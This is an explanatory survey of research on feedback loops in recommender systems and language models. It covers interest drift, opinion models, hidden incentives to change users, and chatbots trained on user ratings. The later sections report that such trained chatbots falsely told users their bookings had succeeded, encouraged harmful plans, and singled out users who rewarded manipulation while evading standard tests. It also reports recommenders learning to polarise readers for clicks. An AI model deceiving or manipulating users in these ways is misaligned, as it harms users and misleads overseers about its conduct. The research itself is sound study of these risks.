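This is the first section's rule for short videos, written in different symbols, with gain 1 + k and fixed point −b/k. Interest settles if k is between −2 and 0. If b is 0 and k is 0.05, each exposure moves interest 5% further from zero, so an interest of 0.1 reaches 0.1 × 1.05^100, or about 13, after 100 exposures. One bad first video could be enough to start the interest at −0.1 instead, and it would then reach about −13.

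Jiang and colleagues set the probability of a click at 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), where μ is the person's interest. That gives 52% for an interest of 0.1 and 99% for an interest of 5. With 5% growth per exposure, her interest reaches 5 after about 80 exposures. The next 20 raise it to 13 but barely change how often she clicks. A platform's logs would therefore show a degenerate interest in cycling as a person clicking on nearly every cycling video she is shown. The theorems also cover interests measured on a bounded scale, where degeneracy means approaching one end.

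### Why better predictions can speed up the drift

Jiang and colleagues then simulated a user and a recommender with 100 items. At each of 5,000 steps, the recommender served five items and the user clicked on any number of them. Her initial interest in each item was a random number between −1 and 1, and each item had a random step size δ between −0.01 and 0.01. A click added δ to her interest in the item, and a failure to click subtracted it. The table lists the five recommenders in order of how fast her interests moved away from their starting values, averaged over 30 runs.

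| Speed of drift | Recommender | How it chose five items |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | Optimal Oracle | the largest values of δ |
| Second | Oracle | her highest current interests, which it knew exactly |
| Third | Thompson sampling | the highest of a set of click rates, each drawn at random from the values that past clicks made plausible |
| Fourth | Upper confidence bound (UCB) | the highest estimated click rates, with a bonus for items it had rarely served |
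| Slowest | Random | any five |

With every recommender except the random one, both the items served and her strongest interests quickly narrowed to five.

An accurate recommender speeds up the drift because it keeps showing the user the same items. It serves the items she is likely to click, her clicks raise her interest in them, and they stay at the top of the list. Her interest in an item with a δ of 0.009 can rise by up to 45 points if she sees it at all 5,000 steps. Random serving would show it to her about 250 times, for a gain of at most 2.25 points. With a recommender that makes mistakes, the possible gain is between these two.

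However, drift became faster when Jiang and colleagues added a little random error to the Oracle's estimates. The exact Oracle keeps recommending a user's early favourites, even if her interest in them grows slowly. With small errors, it sometimes recommends other items, and those in which her interest grows faster can replace the early favourites. Adding more error slowed the drift again. The fastest drift therefore came from using information about which interests would grow, which matters more than information about what she likes now. The Optimal Oracle had this information and also collected the most clicks in the long run, so training a recommender for long-run clicks would reward learning to predict which interests will grow.

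Jiang and colleagues write that their second theorem applies to every item in the simulation, but this can't be right for items with a negative δ. For those items, a click lowers the user's interest and not clicking raises it, as when a listener tires of a song she hears often and misses it when she doesn't hear it. This pushes her interest back towards zero. About half of the items are of this kind, and the runaway interests come from the other half.

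This simulation uses no data on real people's behaviour. Jiang and colleagues do cite a 2014 analysis by Nguyen and colleagues of MovieLens, a site where people rate films. Over time, the site recommended a narrower range of films, and its users engaged with a narrower range too. This is consistent with interests drifting as they do in the model. But people can also settle into favourites without recommendations, and records of behaviour don't show the underlying interests.

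### Forgetting, exploration and new items

*Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems* (Khritankov and Pilkevich, 2021) adds two kinds of randomness to a similar model. The first is noise with an average of zero, which makes the user click on some things she would usually skip and skip some she would usually click. This slows the drift but doesn't stop it. The second is a restart, in which her interest falls all or part of the way back to where it began. Real interests can end like this for reasons unrelated to the recommender, such as when someone finishes a race she was training for and stops wanting cycling videos.

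Restarts limit the loop. If each click adds 0.005 on average, 5,000 clicks without a restart add 25. With a 1% chance of a full restart at each step, she goes about 100 steps between restarts, and the expected gain never exceeds about 0.5. This works because her interest grows by fixed amounts. If it grew by 5% per exposure, a 1% chance of a restart would only reduce the average growth factor from 1.05 to 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04, and her average interest would still grow without limit. Preventing that would take a restart chance above about 4.8%. Even when the average is bounded, rare long runs without a restart can still occur, so her interest can remain weakly degenerate.

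A platform can control what it recommends, though it can't make people forget. Jiang and colleagues recommend continuous random exploration, in which the recommender keeps trying items it wouldn't otherwise choose. This spreads exposures over more items, but it only delays degeneration. If the list of items is fixed, even a random recommender serves each item infinitely often, and any interest prone to degenerate eventually does.

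To prevent degeneracy in the worst case, the recommender must serve each item only a finite number of times. It therefore needs a supply of new items that grows at least in proportion to time. If it serves five items per step and shows each at most 50 times, it needs a new item every ten steps.

In 10,000-step simulations by Jiang and colleagues, whether a growing pool of items kept interests from becoming degenerate depended on the recommender. The two Oracles produced degenerate interests however fast the pool grew, because they could keep recommending the old favourites. Thompson sampling prevented this only when the pool grew in proportion to time. The random and UCB recommenders seemed to prevent it with slower growth, proportional to the square root of time, but this may be because the simulation was short. By step 10,000 that pool holds 600 items with an average of about 83 exposures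 each, which can move an interest by at most 0.83. By step 1,000,000 the average would be about 980 exposures, enough to move it by almost 10.

New items also have to be new to the person's interests. If she is interested in cycling rather than in particular videos, the thousandth cycling video is another exposure to the same item. An "item" in the model can be a whole category, but the model assumes that interests in different items are independent. A video platform gains new videos every minute but new categories much more rarely, so a growing catalogue may offer less protection than it seems to.

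### When many people share a recommender

A recommender that serves many people can also create a loop between them, because one person's choices affect what it offers to others. Suppose two songs are equally good and 100 listeners each play one of them every day. Half choose for themselves and split evenly between the songs. The other half follow the recommender, which suggests whichever song has more plays so far. If song A leads by 51 to 49 after the first day, it gets 75 plays on every later day and song B gets 25.

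This is an example of popularity bias, a recommender's tendency to favour popular items more than their quality warrants. Song A looks three times as appealing in the log, and a recommender trained on that log would predict plays quite well. The loop also makes people's choices more alike, which is called homogenisation. Two listeners picked at random now play the same song 62.5% of the time, up from 50%, though nobody's taste has changed.

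Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) call the underlying problem algorithmic confounding, because the log mixes what people like with what the system showed them. In their simulations, recommenders trained on such logs made users' behaviour more alike and reduced the benefit to users. Dean and Morgenstern (2022) point out in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* that these simulated users had limited knowledge of what they would enjoy, which matters because a user who knew exactly could ignore a bad suggestion. Mansoury and colleagues (2020), also using simulations, found that feedback amplifies popularity bias. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) write in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* that both sets of simulations show how small initial biases become large imbalances as users and algorithms adapt to each other.

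Barlacchi and colleagues trained several kinds of recommender on the purchase records of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of Last.fm, a music service. They then simulated the users' later choices. At each choice, a user picked from the recommended list with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose on their own. They retrained the recommender at regular intervals on the resulting choices.

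The "diversity paradox" in the title refers to the pattern in the first section's retail example, where recommendations widen the range of things each person buys but concentrate overall purchases. Barlacchi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared final results at different adoption rates. Users who followed recommendations more often could have more varied consumption, while collective variety often fell, depending on the recommender and the market. But when they held the adoption rate fixed and followed users over time, individual variety fell with every recommender, in both retail and music.

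These findings are compatible. Suppose that people who rarely follow recommendations go from ten categories a month to eight, and people who often follow them go from fourteen to eleven. Someone who compared the two groups only at the end might conclude that recommendations broaden people's tastes, even though both groups have narrowed.

Whether the recommender causes the narrowing is less clear. Barlacchi and colleagues report that the adoption rate mainly affected how much variety there was, not how it changed over time. When simulated users chose alone, 40% of their options were currently popular items and another 40% were items they had often chosen before. That rule could narrow consumption by itself. So although the simulation starts from real records, much of what happens next depends on assumptions about how users behave.

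Mauro and colleagues (2026) simulated recommendations of places to visit. Barlacchi and colleagues list this study among those in which individual variety rises while collective variety falls, with visits concentrating in fewer places over the long run. As in retail and music, a rise in individual variety needs to be checked within each group, because variety can decline in every group even when a comparison between groups shows a rise.

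### Opinions with an anchor

Interests in the model of Jiang and colleagues can run away because nothing pulls them back. Opinions may behave differently, since people bring convictions with them. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, study one reader of a news aggregator. Her opinion on some issue, o, lies between −1 and 1. She also has a prejudice, which is her initial opinion and keeps pulling her back. Each article is either for the issue (+1) or against it (−1). In one version of the model,

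new opinion = 0.15 × prejudice + 0.70 × current opinion + 0.15 × article.

She clicks on an article in favour with probability (1 + o)/2 and on one against with probability (1 − o)/2. The aggregator tracks the click rate for each side. It shows an article from the side with the higher rate 95% of the time and one from the other side 5% of the time.

Suppose her prejudice is 0.3, mildly in favour. If the aggregator mostly shows articles in favour, the average article is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Her opinion stops changing when o = 0.045 + 0.70o + 0.135, which gives 0.6, twice her initial opinion. But if she clicks on an opposing article early on and skips one in favour, the aggregator may start showing mostly opposing articles. Her opinion can then settle at −0.3, and opposing articles will keep the higher click rate. With a random feed, her opinion would average 0.15.

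As long as the aggregator keeps favouring the same side, the gain is 0.7, meaning each step keeps 70% of a deviation, and her average opinion settles. The same person can therefore end up firmly in favour or mildly opposed, depending on a few early clicks. With these weights, both outcomes are possible for any prejudice between −0.9 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.20 on her prejudice and 0.10 on the article, the range would shrink to between −0.45 and 0.45.

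The aggregator benefits from the shift in the user's opinion. She clicks on 77% of articles when her opinion rests at 0.6 and 63.5% when it rests at −0.3, compared with 50% when the feed is random. Showing the less successful side 25% of the time instead of 5% would lower her resting opinion from 0.6 to 0.4, but it would also lower her click rate from 77% to 60%. Rossi and colleagues prove that, for a given user, the extra clicks depend only on how far the feed has shifted her opinion, so adjusting the amount of randomness can't avoid this trade-off.

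They measure the shift from the opinion that a random feed would produce. By that standard, the extra randomness reduces the distortion from 0.45 to 0.25. Measured from her initial opinion of 0.3, the distortion falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The random feed itself moves her from 0.3 to 0.15, so the opinion it produces isn't obviously the right standard for what she would endorse.

In the model, a headline moves a reader's opinion whether or not she clicks, and an article she disagrees with moves it as much as one she likes. She is more likely to click on articles she agrees with, but this affects her opinion only because the aggregator learns from her clicks. Rossi and colleagues call this assumption conservative, because a reader influenced only by the articles she chose to read would move further towards her own side.

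### Tastes that turn towards what they meet

Dean and Morgenstern assume instead that people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. They represent a person's taste and each item as arrows of length 1 in a space of features. For films, the features might be genres or themes. Her affinity for a film is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, so it is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposites. If p is her taste and q is the film, her taste after watching points in the direction of

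p + η(p·q)q,

where p·q is her affinity for the film and η is how impressionable she is. A film she dislikes has a negative affinity, so it pushes her taste away.

If the recommender keeps serving one film, each viewing divides the tangent of the angle by 1 + η. Suppose the film starts 60° from her taste, an affinity of 0.5, and η is 0.1. After ten viewings the angle is about 34° and the affinity 0.83. After thirty, the angle is under 6° and the affinity is above 0.99. Any film that she likes a little will become a near-perfect match, so the recommender doesn't need to find the best one for her. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the total shortfall from perfect ratings stays below a fixed amount however long this continues. High ratings in such a system are therefore weak evidence of how well it served the taste she came with.

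Earlier work on the same rule found that showing everyone the same content drives a population towards two opposite poles. Personalised content doesn't necessarily do that. But if there are 20 films and each of 1,000 viewers keeps getting the one nearest to her taste, the viewers end up with at most 20 tastes, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse. Viewers within each group come to share the same taste, though distant groups can still differ.

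They then ask how a recommender could leave tastes unchanged. Mixing films on different sides of a viewer's taste can work because their pulls may cancel, whereas serving only the nearest film still draws her taste towards that film. Suppose there are two features and the recommender picks at random between two films, one 30° to each side of her original taste. Before rescaling, an average viewing multiplies the part of her taste along the original direction by 1 + 0.75η and any sideways deviation by 1 + 0.25η. With an η of 0.1, the deviation shrinks by about 5% per viewing relative to her original taste, so her original taste is stable.

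The pulls also cancel if the films are 60° to each side, but the two factors are swapped and any deviation grows by about 5% per viewing. If she leans slightly towards one film, she likes it more and the other less, so the film she leans towards pulls her harder. A balanced selection can therefore be unstable when its items are too far apart.

For larger catalogues, Dean and Morgenstern give a test for whether some mixture of the available items would keep a given taste stable. If one would, they prove that recommending from it makes a user's taste converge to the given one with high probability, provided that she becomes less impressionable over time in a particular way. If her impressionability stays constant, each item keeps moving her taste and it never quite settles. The recommender also has to know her original taste, which it can infer from her ratings only under certain conditions.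 A recommender that kept her taste stable would also prevent welcome changes, such as coming to love jazz.

### Putting a price on engagement

A platform that knew how opinions respond to content could plan its recommendations in advance. In *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, Mariano and Frasca (2026) examine when such planning goes wrong. In their model, users hold opinions on several related topics. Each opinion changes continuously in response to the user's neighbours in a social network, her inner belief, her opinions on related topics and the stance the recommender shows her. The recommender chooses stances to minimise a total cost over an infinite future.

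The loss function has six terms. For one user and one topic, let x be the user's opinion, where 0 is neutral, and let u be the stance of the content she sees. Let B be the opinion she would settle on without the recommender.

| Term | Form | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | −e·xu | rewards content that shares her side, more so if both are extreme |
| Polarisation | p·x² | penalises opinions far from neutral |
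| Baseline | d·(x − B)² | penalises moving her from where she would otherwise be |
| Effort | r·u² | penalises extreme content |
| Mismatch | m·(u − x)² | penalises content far from her current opinion |
| Exposure gap | f·(u₁ − u₂)² | for two connected users, penalises showing them different content |

The condition of Mariano and Frasca concerns the squares and products in this cost. For one user and one topic, it is

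p + d + m > (e + 2m)² / (4(r + m)).

If the test holds, the quadratic part of the cost is positive unless x and u are both zero. Standard control theory then guarantees that a best policy exists and makes the opinion settle. For a whole network, the test uses the smallest penalties in the population, except in the numerator of the right-hand side, where it uses the largest engagement and mismatch weights. This makes the test safe but stricter than necessary. The test omits the exposure gap because the gap can only add to the cost.

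Suppose that the polarisation, mismatch and effort weights are all 1 and there is no baseline penalty. The cost at any moment is then

2x² + 2u² − (e + 2)xu,

and the condition becomes (e + 2)² < 16, so the engagement weight e must be below 2. To see why 2 is the limit, let the platform show content that exactly matches her opinion, so that u = x. The cost is (2 − e)x². If e is above 2, this is negative, and it falls further as her opinion becomes more extreme.

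Without the condition, stability is no longer guaranteed, but the system may still be stable. Whether it is also depends on how her opinion changes. Suppose her inner belief is neutral and influences her as strongly as the content does, so her opinion changes at the rate u − 2x. To hold her at an opinion x, the platform must keep showing her content twice as extreme. The platform's loss is then (6 − 2e)x² per unit of time, which is negative only if e is above 3.

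So when e is between 2 and 3, the platform benefits from a strong opinion while it lasts, but not enough to justify maintaining it. If e is 2.5, for example, the best policy is to show content about 1.29 times as extreme as her current opinion. Her opinion still returns to neutral, but at a rate of 0.71, compared with 1 without the recommender. When e is above 3, the platform can reduce its total cost without limit by holding her at ever more extreme opinions. The model doesn't limit how extreme content can be, although real content does have a limit.

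When e is exactly 3, no best policy exists. The platform can always lower its total cost by letting the user's opinion return to neutral more slowly, but it loses the benefit if it never lets the opinion return at all. The total cost therefore has a lower limit that the platform can approach but never reach. The lack of a best policy is one of five kinds of failure for which Mariano and Frasca construct examples.

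A second kind of failure can occur when the cost is never negative but does not reflect some changes in opinion. In the one-user model, weights of 8.5 on polarisation, 0.5 each on effort and mismatch, and 5 on engagement give a cost of (u − 3x)². The platform can keep this at zero, its lowest possible value, by always showing content three times as extreme as the user's opinion (u = 3x). Her opinion then changes at the rate 3x − 2x = x, so it grows exponentially. The reward for engagement cancels the large penalty on polarisation.

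With several topics or users, a best policy can exist even when some opinions grow without limit under it. In one of Mariano and Frasca's examples, a user's opinion on one topic settles while her opinion on another grows. In another example, ten connected users also have inner beliefs that pull them away from neutral. On one topic, the differences between their opinions settle at fixed values, but their average opinion grows without limit. A platform that measured polarisation only by how much its users disagreed would miss this growth.

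The last kind of failure concerns the form of the policy. Mariano and Frasca look for a policy that responds in proportion to opinions and adds a constant to correct for the pull of inner beliefs. For some weights, no constant satisfies the required equations, so they can't construct a policy of this form, though other kinds may exist.

Meeting the condition makes the system stable, but not necessarily aligned with what users want. The polarisation penalty takes neutrality as the ideal, so it applies even to well-founded convictions. The baseline penalty is closer to a user's own standard, but it also applies to changes of mind that she is glad of.

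All three opinion models assume a rule for how content changes people. Rossi and colleagues assume the opposite of Dean and Morgenstern about what happens when someone sees content she dislikes. Mariano and Frasca also assume that the platform knows everyone's opinions, who influences whom and how strongly people's inner beliefs pull on their opinions. In the one-user example, halving the pull of the user's inner belief would lower the engagement weight at which the loop breaks down from 3 to about 2.33. A platform would therefore have to know how firmly its users hold their beliefs to safely set the weight above the guaranteed limit of 2.

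## Incentives to change the people who give the feedback

In Mariano and Frasca's model, the platform uses information about how its users' opinions respond to content to plan what to show them. Users' interests can also drift without such planning, as a side effect of showing people what they already like. A system has an incentive to change people only if it scores better once they have changed. This distinction matters because further training can make a system increasingly effective at causing changes that raise its score, but does not favor enlarging changes that are only side effects.

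*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a learner's input data caused by the learner's own behaviour. Suppose a developer scores a news recommender on how well it predicts clicks. The score rises if the recommender learns more about its readers, but also if the readers become easier to predict, because their interests narrow or the unpredictable ones leave. Such shifts can be welcome. A collision alarm is meant to make drivers brake, which changes the data on collisions.

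Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if a behaviour would improve the learner's score. The incentive is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would acquire the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way. If some readers are harder to predict than others, the news recommender has an incentive to drive them away. Training that scores each prediction separately can hide this incentive, because no prediction's score depends on who visits next week. Even if the incentive is revealed, the recommender may not pursue it if learning which articles drive those readers away is too hard. So a recommender that behaves well may still have the incentive, and changing the training method could reveal it.

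### Two tests for a hidden incentive

Krueger and colleagues built two tiny problems, each with an intended and an unintended way to improve the score. The problems are so simple that a learner will almost certainly use the unintended way once training reveals it.

In the prediction test, the learner guesses two random numbers each round, A and B, and its loss is the sum of the squared errors. Both numbers average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the learner's guess for B is above 0.5, A will be zero in the next round. If A and B otherwise have a variance of 1, guessing zero for both gives an average loss of 2 per round. Guessing just over 0.5 for B raises the expected squared error on B from 1 to about 1.25, but removes the next round's error on A. A learner that always does this has an average loss of about 1.25 per round.

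Ordinary gradient descent passes this test. In each round, it moves the guesses in the direction that would have reduced that round's error. The previous round's guess has already determined how much A varies, so the gradient doesn't include the benefit of a high guess for B, and the guess for B returns towards zero.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on both moves.

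| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the reward in the next round by 1. Constant cooperation therefore earns 0 per round and constant defection earns −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to count only the current reward, so it should defect. Cooperating fails the test because the learner gives up reward now to improve the situation it will face later. A recommender would do the same if it showed a reader a less appealing article today to make her more predictable tomorrow.

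Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, an outer loop that developers use to find good training settings. It runs many learners in parallel. After a fixed number of rounds, it scores them, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate.

The outer loop copies whatever scored well, including behaviour that the inner training would never have favoured. In the prediction test, a learner whose guess for B happens to be above 0.5 has no error on A in the next round. If the outer loop scores the learners in that round, this learner is likely to rank near the top, and its high guess spreads through the population. Failures were more common when the outer loop copied learners more often and when the population was larger, because a larger population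 is more likely to contain such an outlier.

Learners failed even when the outer loop scored them after every round, which seems to keep later rewards out of the score. This can happen because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round as well, so its current reward partly reflects its own past actions. In an example adapted from Krueger and colleagues, five learners all cooperate until one switches to defection. It earns 0.5, the best score, so the outer loop copies it over one of the others. Two rounds later, both defectors face the results of their own earlier defections and earn −0.5 each, while the cooperators earn 0. The outer loop then starts replacing defectors with cooperators.

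The same correlation can mislead a learner with no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested one that kept a running average of the immediate reward from each move and usually chose the move with the higher average. From a starting point chosen to favour cooperation, it mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. Because it tended to repeat its previous move, it mainly compared cooperating after cooperation, which earns 0, with defecting after defection, which earns −0.5. Training a learner only on immediate reward therefore does not guarantee that it will ignore how its moves affect later rewards.

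### Moving learners between environments

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which rotates the learners through parallel copies of the environment. If a learner makes a sacrifice, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit, so the outer loop no longer favours the learner that made the sacrifice. In both tests, context swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training, although groups of ten learners that were scored every round still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

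The remedy did not work in a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing an article always raised the reader's interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw visited more often. Some drift was therefore certain, but population-based training added to it. Recommenders trained this way became accurate sooner, and both the readers' interests and the mix of readers changed faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of reader usually made up almost all of the audience. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, which suggests that less accurate ones couldn't exploit the incentive.

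Context swapping did not noticeably reduce this drift. Krueger and colleagues think the copies of the news service grew too different for one strategy to suit them all. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt point out in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) that each learner also returns to the same copy after a full rotation, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it. When they reran the simulation, swapping slowed the drift at first, but it eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and more accurate recommenders caused more drift.

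### The argument and its premises

The general worry about feedback from people rests on four premises:

1. People's feedback is the training signal.
2. The system's output can change that feedback.
3. Changing the feedback sometimes earns more than serving people as they are.
4. A capable optimiser with a long enough horizon will find such changes and use them.

The first premise holds for recommenders trained on clicks and chatbots trained on ratings. The signal's source affects what a developer can fix. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a causal route from a recommendation to a reader's opinions, then to her later clicks and so to the reward. User tampering is learnable if changing her opinions along this route would raise the reward. A recommender exploits user tampering if it sometimes makes a recommendation that the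 same training would not have produced if recommendations didn't affect opinions. The clicks are still counted correctly, so safeguards that stop a system from altering its own reward function don't help.

The second premise is easy to accept in a weak form, since content clearly affects people somewhat, but the size of the effect on real platforms is less clear. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) cite experiments in which content changed people's moods, beliefs and preferences, but note that nobody had yet measured how often recommenders manipulate preferences in practice.

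The third premise depends on how easily people change and how long the system has to benefit. Suppose a left-wing reader clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. Each right-wing article she sees annoys her and raises her click rate on left-wing articles by a tenth, up to a maximum of 75%. If a recommender shows her 30 left-wing articles, it can expect 12 clicks. If it shows seven right-wing articles first, it loses about two clicks, but she then clicks on 75% of the remaining 23 articles, for an expected total of about 18 clicks. If it has eight or fewer articles to show, including right-wing ones never increases the expected total.

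The click rates and the maximum come from a simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, but the rise of a tenth is made up for illustration. They trained a recommender on five readers, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, using Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action from experience. The recommender used roughly the first quarter of its 30 recommendations to find out which side a reader was on. In the next quarter it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, and after that mostly articles from the reader's own side. It used the same strategy on new readers. With the centrist, whose tastes it could not change, it recommended what the reader already liked.

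A simple rule earned about as much reward as the full strategy. It picked sources at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with the source that had the best click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans infer that safer policies can earn similar rewards. But ten random picks include about three from the opposing side, so the simple rule also polarises readers a little, and the comparison doesn't show how much a policy that didn't polarise them would earn. Although the full strategy had little advantage over the simple rule, training arrived at it each time Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated the training, so even a small advantage can determine what a recommender learns. These results all depend on their assumption that opposing articles polarise readers.

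The fourth premise puts too much weight on long horizons. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) separates three effects of a longer horizon. It brings slower kinds of influence within reach, and it gives influence more time to make up for any score lost in achieving it, as with the eight-article limit above. But it also lets the system take into account delayed harm to its own score. Clickbait raises clicks today and reduces trust later, so a recommender with a long horizon might avoid clickbait that one with a short horizon would serve. Shortening the horizon therefore removes some incentives to influence people and creates others.

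Carroll and colleagues prove that a long horizon always favours influence in one case. Suppose a person has one of two sets of preferences and can never return from the second to the first. If the second allows even a slightly higher average reward, every optimal policy over a sufficiently long horizon will change the person. The theorem applies to optimal policies, which real training may not find.

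### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models would find harmful ways to earn good ratings. The experiments began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each iteration, the chatbot talked to simulated users, and another language model supplied their thumbs up or thumbs down. Training then made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and the next iteration used the updated chatbot.

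One group of users sought a therapist's approval for harmful plans, such as taking drugs or stealing, and rated the chatbot well if it approved. Others asked it to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error. A third group was unsure whether to try something harmful. If they went ahead, the simulation gave them a pleasant experience, which improved their later ratings. (A fourth setting, political questions, mainly tested for sycophancy.)

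Within a few iterations, the chatbot learned to encourage the harmful plans. It falsely claimed that bookings had succeeded, or cast doubt on whether the user should travel. It left out the drawbacks when talking to undecided users, and many more of those users went ahead. Harmful behaviour also increased in other models of up to 27 billion parameters.

Not every therapy user would reward such approval, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share who would to 2%. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This maximises the ratings, since most users would have marked the harmful replies down. It also makes the problem hard to detect. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, this chatbot scored no differently from the original.

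The remedies had mixed results. Adding examples of safe behaviour, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the test scores. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. That helped in some settings, but in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about success and more often steered users away from booking. The chatbot's written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning either, because the chatbot almost always used it to justify the harmful advice as good for the user.

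These results support the fourth premise without the long horizon, since the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. (Training on up to ten steps was too unstable to make the behaviour noticeably worse.) The results are weaker evidence that training teaches systems to change people. The therapy conversations had a single exchange, so the chatbot only had to learn which users would reward bad advice and didn't need to change what anyone wanted. The case of the undecided users fits the argument better, because the chatbot's advice changed what they did and therefore how they rated it.

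Williams and colleagues also wrote the exploitable ratings into the simulation. They tested whether a model would learn to pick out the users who give such ratings, not how many of these users exist. They argue that the result matters even if only a small minority of real users give exploitable ratings. This is plausible, but they don't establish how large that minority is. Wen and colleagues provide some support with a study of real people, which found that training on human feedback can teach models to convince people that wrong answers are right.

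### Which preferences should count

Some changes in people are welcome, like the taste for jazz in the first section, although change has been treated as a fault so far. An objection to an incentive to change people must therefore specify whose judgement it uses, since the same person may judge the change differently at different times.

An example from Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper shows how these candidates conflict. Each day, a system can show Bob conspiracy videos or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates a day of videos at −100. One day of videos turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further day of them at +100. If the system then does nothing for a day, he returns to his natural state. Suppose Bob rates doing nothing at 0 in either state, and the system plans for five days.

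| Whose judgement counts | Total for showing the videos every day | Better plan |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −500 | do nothing |
| Bob's on each day | −100 + 400 = 300 | show them |
| Bob's at the end | 500 | show them |
| Bob's as it would have been without the system | −500 | do nothing |

Judging each day by Bob's preferences on that day is similar to what a recommender does when it maximises clicks over time. Judging by his final preferences is worse, because any change the system completes will then count as justified. Once his preferences had changed, Bob would approve even if the plan lasted only one day.

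Bob's initial preferences seem safer here only because he started out sceptical. If he already believes the conspiracies when the system arrives, showing him the videos every day scores +500 by his initial preferences, so the system would maintain a belief that he would have lost after a day without it. Showing the videos every day scores 100 − 400 = −300 by the preferences he would have had without the system, so a system that used this baseline would not maintain his belief.

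An assistant that serves a person's initial preferences can also have an incentive to change that person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he has never pursued it. An assistant that served this ambition would encourage him to write, but life as a poet would make him hate being one. The assistant would then have to keep pushing him to satisfy a wish he no longer has. But earlier wishes should sometimes take priority, as when Alice asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food because she expects to ask for a burger later.

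Judging a system by the preferences its user would have had without it is appealing, but it gives the system no credit for improving those preferences. A swimming coach judged this way would not help a user who would never have overcome her fear of water alone, because without the coach her preferences would still be fearful. Her ratings of the lessons could match Bob's ratings of the videos, at −100 for the first and +100 for later ones. Most people would still approve of the coach and not of the videos, because they care about what the activity is and how it changes the user, which the ratings don't show.

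Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. One of their own proposals allows influence only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could have. The natural Bob would veto the videos, which seems right, but the fearful swimmer would also veto her lessons. They suggest that no single objective may be correct, though they find it somewhat reassuring that people often help one another acceptably without one.

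### Penalising the shift

A developer can still compare several standards before deploying a system. Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose using past behaviour to learn how users' preferences change, then simulating how a new recommender would change them. They approximate having no recommender with one that recommends at random. They tested this on simulated users who chose more predictably when they held certain preferences, so a recommender could do better by moving users towards those preferences.

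They compared a recommender trained only for long-run engagement with one whose objective also gave equal weight to two other scores. The first score measured how much users would have valued the same items under their initial preferences. The second measured how much they would have valued them under the preferences they would have developed from random recommendations.

| Preferences used to value the chosen items | Engagement only | Penalised |
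|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The engagement-only recommender looks better when judged by current preferences and much worse by either of the other standards. A gap this large is a reason to investigate even if nobody has settled which standard is right. The penalised recommender's high scores in the lower two rows are unsurprising, since it trained on them. The 30% drop in engagement that came with those scores is more informative.

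These figures depend on full knowledge of how users change. When Carroll and colleagues instead trained the penalised recommender on a model learned from simulated logs, its three scores summed to 15.52, nearly as high as the 16.05 in the table. The learned model was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. It put the engagement-only recommender's total at 8.91, when the true total was 6.33, but still ranked the penalised one higher. The model also relied on a known rule for how people choose items given their preferences, which a real platform would have to guess.

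As in Rossi and colleagues' model, random recommendations aren't neutral. They moved the simulated users' preferences in the opposite direction from the engagement-only recommender.

### Leaving preferences out of the plan

Farquhar and colleagues try to remove the incentive without deciding which preferences are good. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what one wants for it and deliberate action could easily harm it. Someone's political beliefs are an example. A path-specific objective gives a system credit for all the effects of its actions except those that pass through the delicate part.

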